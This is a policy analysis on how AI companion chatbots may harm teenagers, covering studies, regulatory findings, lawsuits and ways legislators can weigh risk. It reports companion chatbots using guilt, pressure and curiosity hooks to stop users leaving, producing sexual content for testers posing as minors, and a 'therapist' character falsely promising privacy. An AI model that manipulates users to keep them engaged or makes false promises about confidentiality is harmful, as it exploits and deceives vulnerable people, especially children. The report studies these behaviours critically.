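Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they generally gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. In five popular companion apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure, curiosity or similar tactics to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for well-being and produced no such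 replies.

The researchers call these "real farewells", although no human user took part. The replies also cannot show what the companies intended. On apps built for role-play, a character who grabs the user's arm may just be acting out a story. Still, the result for Flourish shows that a company can offer a companion without these replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults (average age 42) talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking for up to 10 minutes.

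| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go", with a hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
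| Begging the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies to the number of messages; time spent rose at most about sixfold. People who got the "before you go" reply stayed out of curiosity, and the other replies led people to write more partly out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they could hurt the chatbot's feelings.

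An extra minute and a half is not dependence. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so the tactics might reduce use over months. Guilt played no part in keeping these adults chatting, but they had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more to a teenager after months of conversation. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

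### How teenagers describe dependence

An earlier study by the same research group, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), examined posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", and kept 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They compared the posts with six components that psychologists use to describe behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. One post can count towards several rows of the table.

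| Component | Meaning | Examples, with number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other activities or with the person's own wishes | Frustrated by their own use (60); put the app before everything else (40) |
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and feelings | Attached to characters (43); obsessive use (30) |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Upset by changes to the app (22); kept thinking about it after quitting (5) |
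| Relapse | The person quits and then returns | Described a relapse (15) |
| Tolerance | The person needs more and more | Started innocently and escalated (13); increased their use (5) |
| Mood modification | The person uses the activity to feel better | Used the app to improve their mood (13) |

Some teenagers wrote that they had skipped classes or meals to keep chatting, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others said they repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used the chatbot less after finding friends, a partner or other things to do, which suggests that some had been using it as a substitute for these.

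The posts match addiction less closely than the six headings suggest. Most posts under withdrawal are about updates that removed characters or features, and a user can be angry about a worse product without being dependent on it. Few posts describe tolerance or relapse, which are more distinctive signs of addiction than frustration with one's own habits. The researchers also say the addiction model may oversimplify what the teenagers felt.

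The much larger follow-up study by Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The researchers used a language model to identify posts likely written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as references to school. In a test of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model accepted were correct by the researchers' labels, but nobody verified any ages. The study adds detail about how attachment feels. One user had a panic attack on finding the site unavailable, and another sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in a chat or in real life.

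The posts in both studies show that some young people want to stop using chatbots and find it very hard, but they can't show how common dependence is. The first study searched for the vocabulary of addiction, and the second used software instructed to prioritise passages about dependence and distress, so both were bound to find many accounts of it. Teenagers who use a chatbot happily are also unlikely to ask a forum how to quit. The posts may miss some of the worst cases too, because teenagers who haven't recognised a problem won't describe one.

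### Replacing people, or expecting too much of them

Thao Ha and her co-authors, whose paper appeared in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in 2026, call the replacement of human conversations with chatbot ones "relational displacement", according to Arizona State University. A girl who asks a chatbot for reassurance after every argument with her boyfriend may get less practice at settling arguments. Asking a chatbot for homework help also removes a reason to call a classmate. The researchers use the term "maladaptive relational learning" for when teenagers come to expect friends and partners to approve of them as quickly as a chatbot does. They think this could leave teenagers more vulnerable to rejection and even to dating violence.

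In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, Ha argues that handing some of teenagers' social learning to a language model will change how they learn about relationships. That is plausible, but little research confirms it. Hopelab's *we still have time* describes a review of the published research on adolescents and AI. Most of the studies concerned education, fewer than 15% addressed mental health, and even fewer looked at companionship or social development.

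The adult evidence fits the second idea slightly better. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less than the neutral group did. A chatbot conversation may still replace an individual conversation with a person. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 adults discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. After a sycophantic conversation, they were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand.

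A chatbot displaces a conversation only if the teenager would otherwise have talked to another person, so a test of displacement must establish what they would have done without it. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers who already use chatbots to a more or less agreeable version for a school year, and use diaries and phone records to count their difficult conversations with other people. To test the second idea, they could ask the teenagers at the start and end how much disagreement they expect in a good friendship, and ask their friends or partners how the teenagers handle arguments. Ha's study could show whether heavier chatbot use comes before such changes, but it does not use random assignment.

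### When the same features help

A chatbot that is patient, warm and always available may be good practice for a shy teenager. One user in the larger Reddit study gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings after rehearsing romantic conversations with a chatbot. Another felt less embarrassed trying out different pronouns with a chatbot than they would have with a person. The parents and experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues also saw value in rehearsing relationships and learning about boundaries, if the conversations suited the child's age. These opinions and individual stories are no better as evidence of benefit than the other posts are as evidence of harm.

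They do make it harder to decide which features a company should remove. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that designers often assume every teenager has a reliable family to turn to. They add that a chatbot that coldly rejects a lonely user may deepen the isolation, and they recommend supportive replies that are honest about coming from a machine. A chatbot could, for example, acknowledge that a 14-year-old feels humiliated without agreeing that all her friends are against her. This would keep much of the warmth and remove the sycophancy, although nobody has shown that it would make teenagers less dependent. The case for keeping manipulative goodbyes is much weaker, since the people in the experiment who kept chatting did not do so because they were enjoying themselves.

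## What is known about sexual, violent and privacy harms?

A sexual message to a 13-year-old is easier to establish than dependence, which takes weeks to appear and which researchers have to separate from everything else in a teenager's life. The message itself is the evidence, as is a sexual image of a child or a record of a child's private conversations that a company kept without permission. The evidence is much stronger for some sexual, violent and privacy harms than for others.

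### Sexual role-play with minors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. It set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram may write. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

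Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said that Meta's policies prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors, though he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. It is hard to see how such an error got past so many departments. Senator Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta preserve its records so that Congress could investigate. The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children.

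Researchers from Common Sense Media, working with Stanford psychiatrists, tested companion chatbots by posing as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* reports that they easily drew the chatbots into inappropriate conversations about sex, even on services whose terms excluded minors. Some companions sent explicit content or offered role-play on taboo subjects. Nina Vasan, one of the psychiatrists, thinks that how quickly this behaviour appeared suggests it isn't rare. But the testers were trying to provoke it and published no failure rates, so the test shows that the safeguards were weak but doesn't measure how often a teenager who isn't looking for sexual content would receive it.

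Companies can reduce the problem. In SAFE-Teen, instructions about young users prevented most failures on romantic or sexual boundaries, and ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role-play. Those tests covered general-purpose models, but a companion app may use a different model with looser instructions.

### What four companion companies told the Australian regulator

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require companies to explain how they protect children. In October 2025 it sent notices to four companion services, asking about the previous three months, and published the answers in March 2026. The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The reports in the last two rows came from around the world, and the companies had confirmed that each involved a breach of their rules.

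| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Safety and moderation staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not covered by its rules | 0 |

The report counts can't be used to rank the services, because they depend on how many people use each service and how actively it looks for abuse. Character.AI is by far the largest, and 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used it, compared with 0.3% for Nomi. Character.AI also employed moderators to confirm reports, while Nomi had seven staff, none dedicated to safety.

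The answers about safeguards are more useful. Chub AI and Nomi did not check both users' messages and the chatbot's output across all their models, and Chai did not check all its output. Nomi relied on a seven-day suspension for users who repeatedly tried to generate child sexual exploitation material. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to the authorities. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions in Australia, but when Australians searched for some companions, it suggested they use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

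The companies' admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent failings. They describe missing protections but don't report harm to children. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults, but neither figure shows how many had sexual conversations. Some of the companies have since tightened their age checks, and eSafety welcomed the changes.

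### Sexual images of minors

Grok is a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress children or put them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The figure is an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, so "at least" is too strong. We can be much more confident that Grok produced such images on a large scale than we can be of the exact number.

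An age limit does little against this harm. The children in these pictures may never have used a chatbot, and keeping every minor off Grok would not stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a neighbour's daughter. A protective rule therefore has to restrict what the model or product will generate for users of any age.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X about images from the Grok chatbot on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It warned that some of the images might amount to child sexual abuse material. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. On 3 February the British data protection regulator announced its own investigation, and Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* describes similar inquiries in the European Union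 and California. The same day, Ofcom set out the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for chatbots. The act deals mainly with material users share with one another, so it covers a picture posted on X more clearly than one generated in a private chat.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a decision. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if regulators don't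 enforce existing rules. The delay supports her concern, since few kinds of content are more clearly illegal than the content at issue.

### How a role-play conversation becomes unsafe

Users can receive sexual or violent content without asking for it. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, interviewed 16 adults who used role-play companions. Some users deliberately tested the limits. One man who repeatedly started sexual conversations said he had to be careful not to go further, because "the system can give you anything". Others received content they had not wanted. One said that characters became sexual or suggestive when the user was not looking for that, and another, who was new to the app, hadn't known what to expect from the character.

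The choice of character matters because people often pick one that suits their mood. One participant who wanted to vent chose a harsh character, which replied with growing hostility. The participant said the exchange fuelled their anger and stayed in their head afterwards. A language model continues the text it is given, so each hostile message probably makes another hostile reply more likely. The same process could gradually make a flirtatious conversation explicit, and a filter that checks one message at a time would have difficulty catching the change.

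Deng and colleagues then built their own platform, which 102 adults used for a week. Its characters were modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated their replies. An automated tool screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two researchers checked those it flagged. About 9.6% involved violence, 6.7% harassment, 0.4% self-harm and 0.1% sex. The least distressed participants had the highest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three groups with more anxiety, loneliness or depression. The researchers emphasise that risky content appeared at less predictable times in those three groups, but one of those groups had only 10 people.

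Much of the violence may have been ordinary adventure fiction. The low figure for sex is weak evidence about commercial apps, because GPT-4.1 may be stricter than the models those apps use and the participants knew they were in a study. All the participants were adults who had used such apps. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how a conversation escalates than the percentages are to how often teenagers encounter such content.

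### Drugs, violence towards others and eating disorders

Researchers have tested chatbots more thoroughly on drug use than on the other two subjects. The models in SAFE-Teen often failed on help with substance misuse, though extra instructions more than halved the failures. Common Sense Media's testers found it easy to start inappropriate conversations about drugs with companion chatbots, but gave no rates. In *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged children to use illegal drugs and commit crimes. Forty attorneys general raised safety concerns in the company's bankruptcy case, which is not a trial of these allegations.

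The evidence on violence towards others is weaker for minors. The same Common Sense Media testers easily elicited talk of violence, but again reported no rates. In the chat logs of 19 users, chatbots sometimes encouraged or assisted violence, but the users whose ages were known were adults. The suit over the shooting at Florida State University also concerns an adult. So there is reason to think a chatbot could encourage a violent teenager, but little evidence on how often this happens.

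The tests on eating disorders mostly show chatbots missing a problem or giving advice without asking for context, rather than encouraging a disorder. eSafety's definition of self-harm material includes content that promotes eating disorders, so its figures don't show how many of the 642 self-harm reports that Character.AI confirmed involved eating disorders.

### What companion apps know about their users

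Children tell chatbots personal things that they might not tell a company. Among the Australian children who had used an AI companion or assistant, 33% had asked for advice about their physical health and 22% had talked about feelings or challenges in their lives. A companion app with memory has to store some of this information to work as intended.

Character.AI's bankruptcy revealed how much user data the company had kept. It filed in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It also included users' profiles, IP addresses, which can indicate where someone lives, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. The states opposing the sale say that the chats include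 sexual exchanges with children and conversations about suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists.

Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a test by two consumer groups, a "therapist" character promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. The promise was false, because the company stores chats and by its own account uses them to train its models. One test can't show how common such promises are. The model had probably just produced what a therapist in a story would say, but a child has no way of knowing that the character's promise doesn't bind the company.

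The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the proposed contract did not limit what the buyer could do with the data or require the buyer to honour deletion requests. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the app and its models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a court hearing was still to come.

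Removing minors' chats from the sale might not be enough. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and people can sometimes recover it. The states therefore also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. They cited cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models, including a 2022 case over data from children under 13.

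The evidence that Character.AI holds this information is strong, since the company offered it for sale. Whether the company collected children's data unlawfully is still in dispute. Kentucky alleges that it failed to get verifiable parental consent for users under 13 and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. OpenAI faces a similar dispute over its acquisition of children's data. According to Bernard and Hendrix, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over this in a federal court in California on 13 October 2026. A judge has not yet decided whether they can sue on behalf of other families.

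### Why lawmakers can act on these harms more easily

Showing that a chatbot made a girl depressed requires estimating how she would have felt without it. A sexual image of her, by contrast, is unlawful however she felt afterwards, and may be unlawful even if she never learns that it exists. A privacy law can also apply without proof of harm, because a company that needs a parent's consent breaks the law by collecting a child's data without that consent. Legislators can therefore prohibit these acts without waiting for trials or long-term studies of teenagers.

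The advantage is smaller where the output is only text. Australia's definition of child sexual exploitation material covers text and AI-generated material, but in the United States a company may argue that free speech protects a written role-play, and Judge Conway left open whether a model's output is speech at all. Legislators would also have to define "romantic" or "sensual" precisely enough for companies to follow. Drugs and violence are even harder to legislate on, because a history lesson may describe a massacre and a health lesson has to discuss drugs. A law on these subjects has to cover what the chatbot helps a child to do, rather than the subject itself.

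A rule about output is also easier to check. A simulated-user test is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a real teenager's mood, but a tester who poses as a 13-year-old and receives an explicit sexual message has directly observed what the law prohibits. Images are an exception, because a tester who gets a chatbot to produce a sexual image of a child may be committing a crime.

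## How can legislators assess the risk before the proof is complete?

Legislators can prohibit sexual images of children without knowing what effect each image had. But a rule meant to prevent depression or suicide depends on a judgement about whether chatbots cause these harms, and the research needed to settle that may take years. A committee that has to vote this session can still assess the risk methodically by considering one harm and one measure at a time.

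### Seven questions for a committee

The committee first names the harm, its possible mechanism and the group exposed to it. It then judges how severe and reversible the harm is, and how strong the evidence of causation is. Finally, it estimates the burdens a measure would impose and writes down what finding would change its conclusion. The table gives these assessments for two harms that people often conflate in public debate.

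| Question | A chatbot helps a suicidal teenager plan an attempt | Ordinary chatbot use makes teenagers depressed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | Death or serious injury | More depression, or worse depression |
| How would it happen? | The chatbot misses indirect signs, or gives way when the user pushes back | Flattery, or fewer conversations with people |
| Who is exposed? | Teenagers who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts; nobody has counted them | Most teenagers, since 64% use chatbots |
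| How severe and reversible is it? | Often irreversible | Serious, but usually treatable |
| How strong is the evidence of cause? | Good evidence that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies; no estimate of how many deaths follow | Weak |
| What would a measure cost? | Required crisis responses: false alarms and interrupted conversations | Limits on all chatbot use: lost information, help with schoolwork and support |
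| What would change the conclusion? | Evidence that crisis responses drive teenagers away without getting them help | A trial in which cutting minors' use improved their mood |

Based on these answers, a committee has good grounds to require chatbots to have a crisis response, even though the evidence of dangerous replies comes mostly from simulated teenagers and adults' chat logs. The case for limiting all chatbot use is much weaker, because the evidence is poor and a limit would affect millions of teenagers who mostly use chatbots to look things up.

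Legislators can keep these two cases apart by naming the harm narrowly. The phrase "harm to mental health" covers both, so a committee that used it could cite a chatbot's bad reply to a suicidal boy as a reason to restrict homework help. The last question is the easiest to skip, but if members write down their answer before the vote, they will find it harder to treat every later result as proof that they were right.

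### Five tests of cause, applied to depression

When researchers can't run an experiment, they usually judge a suspected cause by applying several tests together. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published the best-known list of tests in 1965 and warned that no single one could prove causation or rule it out. Five are especially useful here. Depression among teenage chatbot users is a good example to apply them to because researchers have studied it more than most of the other harms.

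Consistency means that different researchers find the same link in different places, and to a large extent they have. Surveys in several countries have found that young people who confide in chatbots are more depressed, anxious or lonely than others. But most of these surveys questioned people only once, so they share a weakness and could all be misleading even though they agree. For example, in a November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and region. Distress probably leads people to both, so the link doesn't show that talking to a physician causes chatbot use.

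Legislators can check whether the supposed cause came before the harm. In the one study that followed adolescents for this purpose, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later distress. National trends don't suggest a large average effect either. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, according to an annual federal survey reported by the American Hospital Association (AHA). SAMHSA (2026), the agency that runs the survey, described the 2025 trends among adolescents and young adults as encouraging.

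A falling rate of depression doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because it might have fallen further without them. The pandemic was receding over the same years, and the 988 national crisis line opened in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. These or other changes may have lowered the rate by more than chatbots raised it.

The dose test is whether more exposure goes with more harm. Among American adults, daily users of generative AI were more often depressed, and in the four-week trial of ChatGPT, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier. But all of them chose how much they used AI, so this test provides little evidence here.

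A plausible mechanism for harm deserves little weight on its own, because it is almost as easy to think of one for benefit. A chatbot that agrees with everything could reinforce a teenager's hopelessness, or replace a friend who would have challenged that hopelessness. But a chatbot that listens patiently at 2 a.m. might also stop a bad night from getting worse.

Experiments are the strongest of the five tests. The two trials of everyday use found small or undetectable average effects, but both recruited only adults, few of whom used the chatbots heavily. Nobody has run such a trial with minors, the people the law would protect. For depression, then, the link with chatbot use is fairly consistent, but the timing mostly suggests that depression comes first.

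### How many suicides would happen anyway

A count of deaths linked to chatbots means little without an estimate of how many teenage users would have died by suicide if chatbots had no effect. *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, puts the 2024 suicide rate among American adolescents at 5.7 per 100,000. KFF doesn't define adolescents, but its next age group starts at 18. The Forum on Child and Family Statistics' *Child population* projects 25.4 million US residents aged 12 to 17 for that year. Applying the rate to this group gives about 1,450 suicides.

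Other official data are roughly consistent with this estimate of 1,450 suicides among people aged 12 to 17. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) reports that 487 people aged 10 to 14 and 2,106 aged 15 to 19 died by suicide in 2024.

If chatbots had no effect and their users were otherwise like other teenagers, users would account for the same share of teenage suicides as of the teenage population. The table combines the 2024 deaths with usage figures from autumn 2025, so it is an illustration, not a record of actual deaths.

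| Group of teenagers | Share of all teenagers | Suicides expected per year if chatbots had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use any chatbot | 64% | about 930 |
| Use one daily | 28% | about 410 |
| Have asked one for mental health advice | about 16% | about 230 |
| Use Character.AI | 9% | about 130 |

The figure for those who have asked for mental health advice is probably too low, because people who seek it tend to be more distressed. If their risk were twice the average, about 460 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots contributed to none of the deaths.

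The lawsuits described earlier concern the deaths of four teenagers over several years. Even if lawyers found 500 teenagers in a single year who had used a chatbot and then died by suicide, that would be fewer than coincidence alone would produce. The small number of lawsuits is not reassuring either, because most young people who ask a chatbot for advice tell no one, and some parents will never see the conversations. The individual cases are informative because of what the chatbot wrote, and a committee that only counts the cases ignores that information.

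### A high risk in a small group

The same arithmetic shows how a serious danger could escape notice. Suppose that 100,000 American teenagers, about one in 250, talk to a companion chatbot for hours every day, and that this makes them five times as likely to die by suicide. Both numbers are invented. At the average rate, about 6 of them would die by suicide in a year; at five times that rate, about 28 would. The extra deaths would raise the national total for their age group by 1.6%.

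Nobody would see this in the national figures. When about 1,450 deaths are expected, chance alone typically moves the total by about 38, the square root of 1,450. Real changes are larger. Among people aged 15 to 24, the rate fell by more than 10% between 2021 and 2022, from 15.2 to 13.6 per 100,000.

One group can also get worse while the overall trend improves. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* reports that suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people aged 12 to 25 declined between 2021 and 2025. But the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Number of preteen suicides continues to climb in U.S* (2026) reports, from preliminary data, that 194 children aged 8 to 12 died by suicide in 2025, the most since at least 2001. The rate among preteens has risen by an average of 8.2% a year since 2008, long before ChatGPT existed, so the timing of the 2025 deaths is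 not enough to blame chatbots for them.

If researchers knew which 100,000 teenagers were the heavy users, they could easily detect the hypothetical danger, because 28 deaths would almost never occur by chance in a group where 6 were expected. They would then have to rule out that these teenagers were already at five times the usual risk, which is quite possible for teenagers who spend their evenings confiding in a chatbot. To do that, they would need to compare them with equally distressed teenagers who use chatbots less. Studying suicide attempts would give researchers far more cases than studying deaths. The American Association of Suicidology cites a federal estimate that 700,000 people aged 12 to 17 attempted suicide in 2024, nearly 500 times the number who died by suicide.

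### Acting wrongly and waiting wrongly

A legislature can err by restricting a product that is harmless or helpful, or by leaving a harmful one alone. It can't avoid both risks, but it can compare them.

In an invented example, a committee suspects that one feature of a chatbot causes serious injuries. If the suspicion is right, removing the feature would prevent 50 injuries a year. Removal would also lead to 5 injuries a year whether or not the suspicion is right, because some teenagers would lose support they relied on. Removal would then be expected to prevent more injuries than it causes if the chance that the feature is dangerous exceeds 5 in 50, or 10%. If removal led to 30 injuries a year, the committee would need to be more than 60% sure. A measure that causes little harm can therefore be reasonable on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a more harmful one.

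No committee has such numbers, but the calculation is still useful for finding where people disagree. People who want proof before any action implicitly assume that every measure has serious drawbacks, while those who think a single death justifies any measure assume that measures have none.

The case for acting early is that a legislature can repeal a bad law but can't reverse a suicide. Exposure also seems to be growing while researchers work, since RAND's second survey found a larger share of young people asking chatbots for mental health advice than its first. And if companies know that lawmakers won't act until researchers have established a cause, they have a reason not to share the evidence in their records.

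One argument for waiting is that a restriction might harm some teenagers, especially any who receive no treatment and have nobody but a chatbot to ask. A badly designed law could also drive teenagers from ChatGPT to an obscure companion app, which would probably increase the danger, since companion chatbots did far worse than general-purpose ones in the 2025 test of 25 products. These harms can be irreversible too, which weakens the argument that a mistaken law, unlike a death, can be reversed. Laws are also harder to repeal in practice than in theory, because few politicians want to be seen removing a protection for children.

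Waiting makes the most sense when better evidence will arrive soon. Little evidence about minors is likely to arrive soon, because no trial of everyday use is under way and the main American study of teenagers' digital relationships is too small to support conclusions about suicide. That makes waiting hard to defend, though the case for it is much stronger for broad restrictions than for narrow safeguards or demands for information.

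Legislators can also make a rule's effects easier to measure by starting it at different times in different places. Researchers could then compare teenagers who already had the protection with similar teenagers who didn't, which would be impossible if every company had to change its product everywhere on the same day. The 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by July 2026 may allow some comparisons of this kind, although the states differ in other ways too.

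### How Virginia's study reached its conclusion

In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, which reviewed the literature, interviewed interested groups and reported in August. JCOTS found "little scientific evidence supporting generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. It said the evidence was limited because the technology is new and it is hard to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life.

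JCOTS recommended legislation anyway. It argued that the extreme harms some users have suffered require a response, and that companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. It also argued that researchers and the public need information that companies hold, and that a law can compel companies to release it. Its proposals include a review of the collected data after one year, so that the legislature could correct its own mistakes.

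To support the argument from extreme harm, JCOTS cites written evidence submitted to the British government by a group that includes the psychologist Amy Orben. The group wrote that documented harm to individuals has historically been enough to force changes to other unsafe products. The comparison holds only for some chatbot harms. An engineer can find the fault in a child's broken car seat by examining it, whatever the national accident figures show. Similarly, when a chatbot helps a child plan a suicide, the fault is visible in the chat log. But when a teenager becomes lonelier over a year of friendly conversations, the log shows no such fault, and that kind of harm is hard to assess without population evidence.

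Some of JCOTS's evidence is weaker than JCOTS suggests. For example, it repeats without comment the doubtful figure of one third for chatbots encouraging violence, which comes from the logs of 19 users. Its conclusion still holds, because it depends mainly on the severity of a few cases and on the lack of information. That reasoning supports both safeguards against extreme harm and demands for data, but it would not by itself justify excluding all minors.

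### The comparison with social media

JCOTS draws three lessons from social media, where American states began to pass specific laws only within the last three years. Companies' voluntary commitments mostly did not work, scientific evidence alone did not produce timely solutions, and a lack of public data delayed action. Much of what the public knows about the platforms' safety comes from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. In March 2026, for example, New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety.

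Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager, as JCOTS accepts. It cites a 2019 review by Orben of more than 80 earlier reviews and major studies, which found a small negative correlation between social media use and well-being, in a field dominated by low-quality research. If the average effect is close to zero, legislators who held back may have avoided a serious mistake, and the claim that they waited too long on social media is a poor argument for hurrying to act on chatbots.

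The objection weakens some of the lessons more than others. Testers can check whether a company's parental controls work as promised without knowing how social media affects mood, so the lesson about voluntary commitments still holds. The lesson about data also holds, since the argument has gone unresolved for more than a decade partly because researchers have had to rely on what teenagers remember about their use. JCOTS quotes Orben and the researcher J. Nathan Matias, who write that companies in several fields have used scientific uncertainty "to delay accountability".

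The claim that science was too slow is the weakest of the three. It assumes that effective solutions existed and that legislators should have adopted them earlier, which critics dispute. Taken alone, it would also justify acting on almost any fear about a new technology. Orben and her colleagues are more careful, because they base the case for action on extreme harm to some children rather than on average harm.

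### What a legislature can demand from companies

Legislators can require information with little harm to teenagers, provided that the law protects their privacy, and the information will be useful whatever the evidence eventually shows. Each kind of information has a weakness that the law should anticipate.

| Demand | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before and after launch | Whether the company knew of a failure and released the product anyway | The company chooses what to test |
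| Counts of incidents and complaints | Which failures recur, and in which age groups | A company that looks harder finds more |
| Usage by age, including the heaviest users | How many minors are exposed | Many children give a false age |
| Internal research and rejected safeguards | Whether a safer design was available | Companies may stop doing research |
| Access for independent researchers | Whether users who got different replies fared differently | Chats are extremely private |

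Incident counts are of little use without usage data, as the Australian regulator's figures on companion apps showed. If a law requires companies to disclose only the research they already have, they may stop doing research so that they have nothing to disclose. Legislators can prevent this by requiring specified tests.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent detailed orders requiring Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not first have to accuse any company of breaking the law.

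The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to answer under oath. It covers any product that uses generative AI to simulate human-like communication, such as emotional support, advice or entertainment, so a company can't avoid the order by calling its chatbot an assistant. The companies must report monthly users by age group, monthly complaints about the chatbot's output, and the number of reports that a minor has suffered or may suffer harm. They must also describe the safeguards they considered but did not adopt, and explain why. Finally, they must produce any research linking the product to harm and documents about concerns their employees raised.

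The order covers daily minutes of use in each age group at the median, the 75th percentile and the 95th percentile, which only the heaviest 5% of users exceed. These figures are much more useful than an average, but they could still miss the people who matter most, because the 100,000 heavy users in the invented example would be the top 0.6% of about 16 million teenage chatbot users. A legislature that copies the order should also request figures for the 99th percentile and above.

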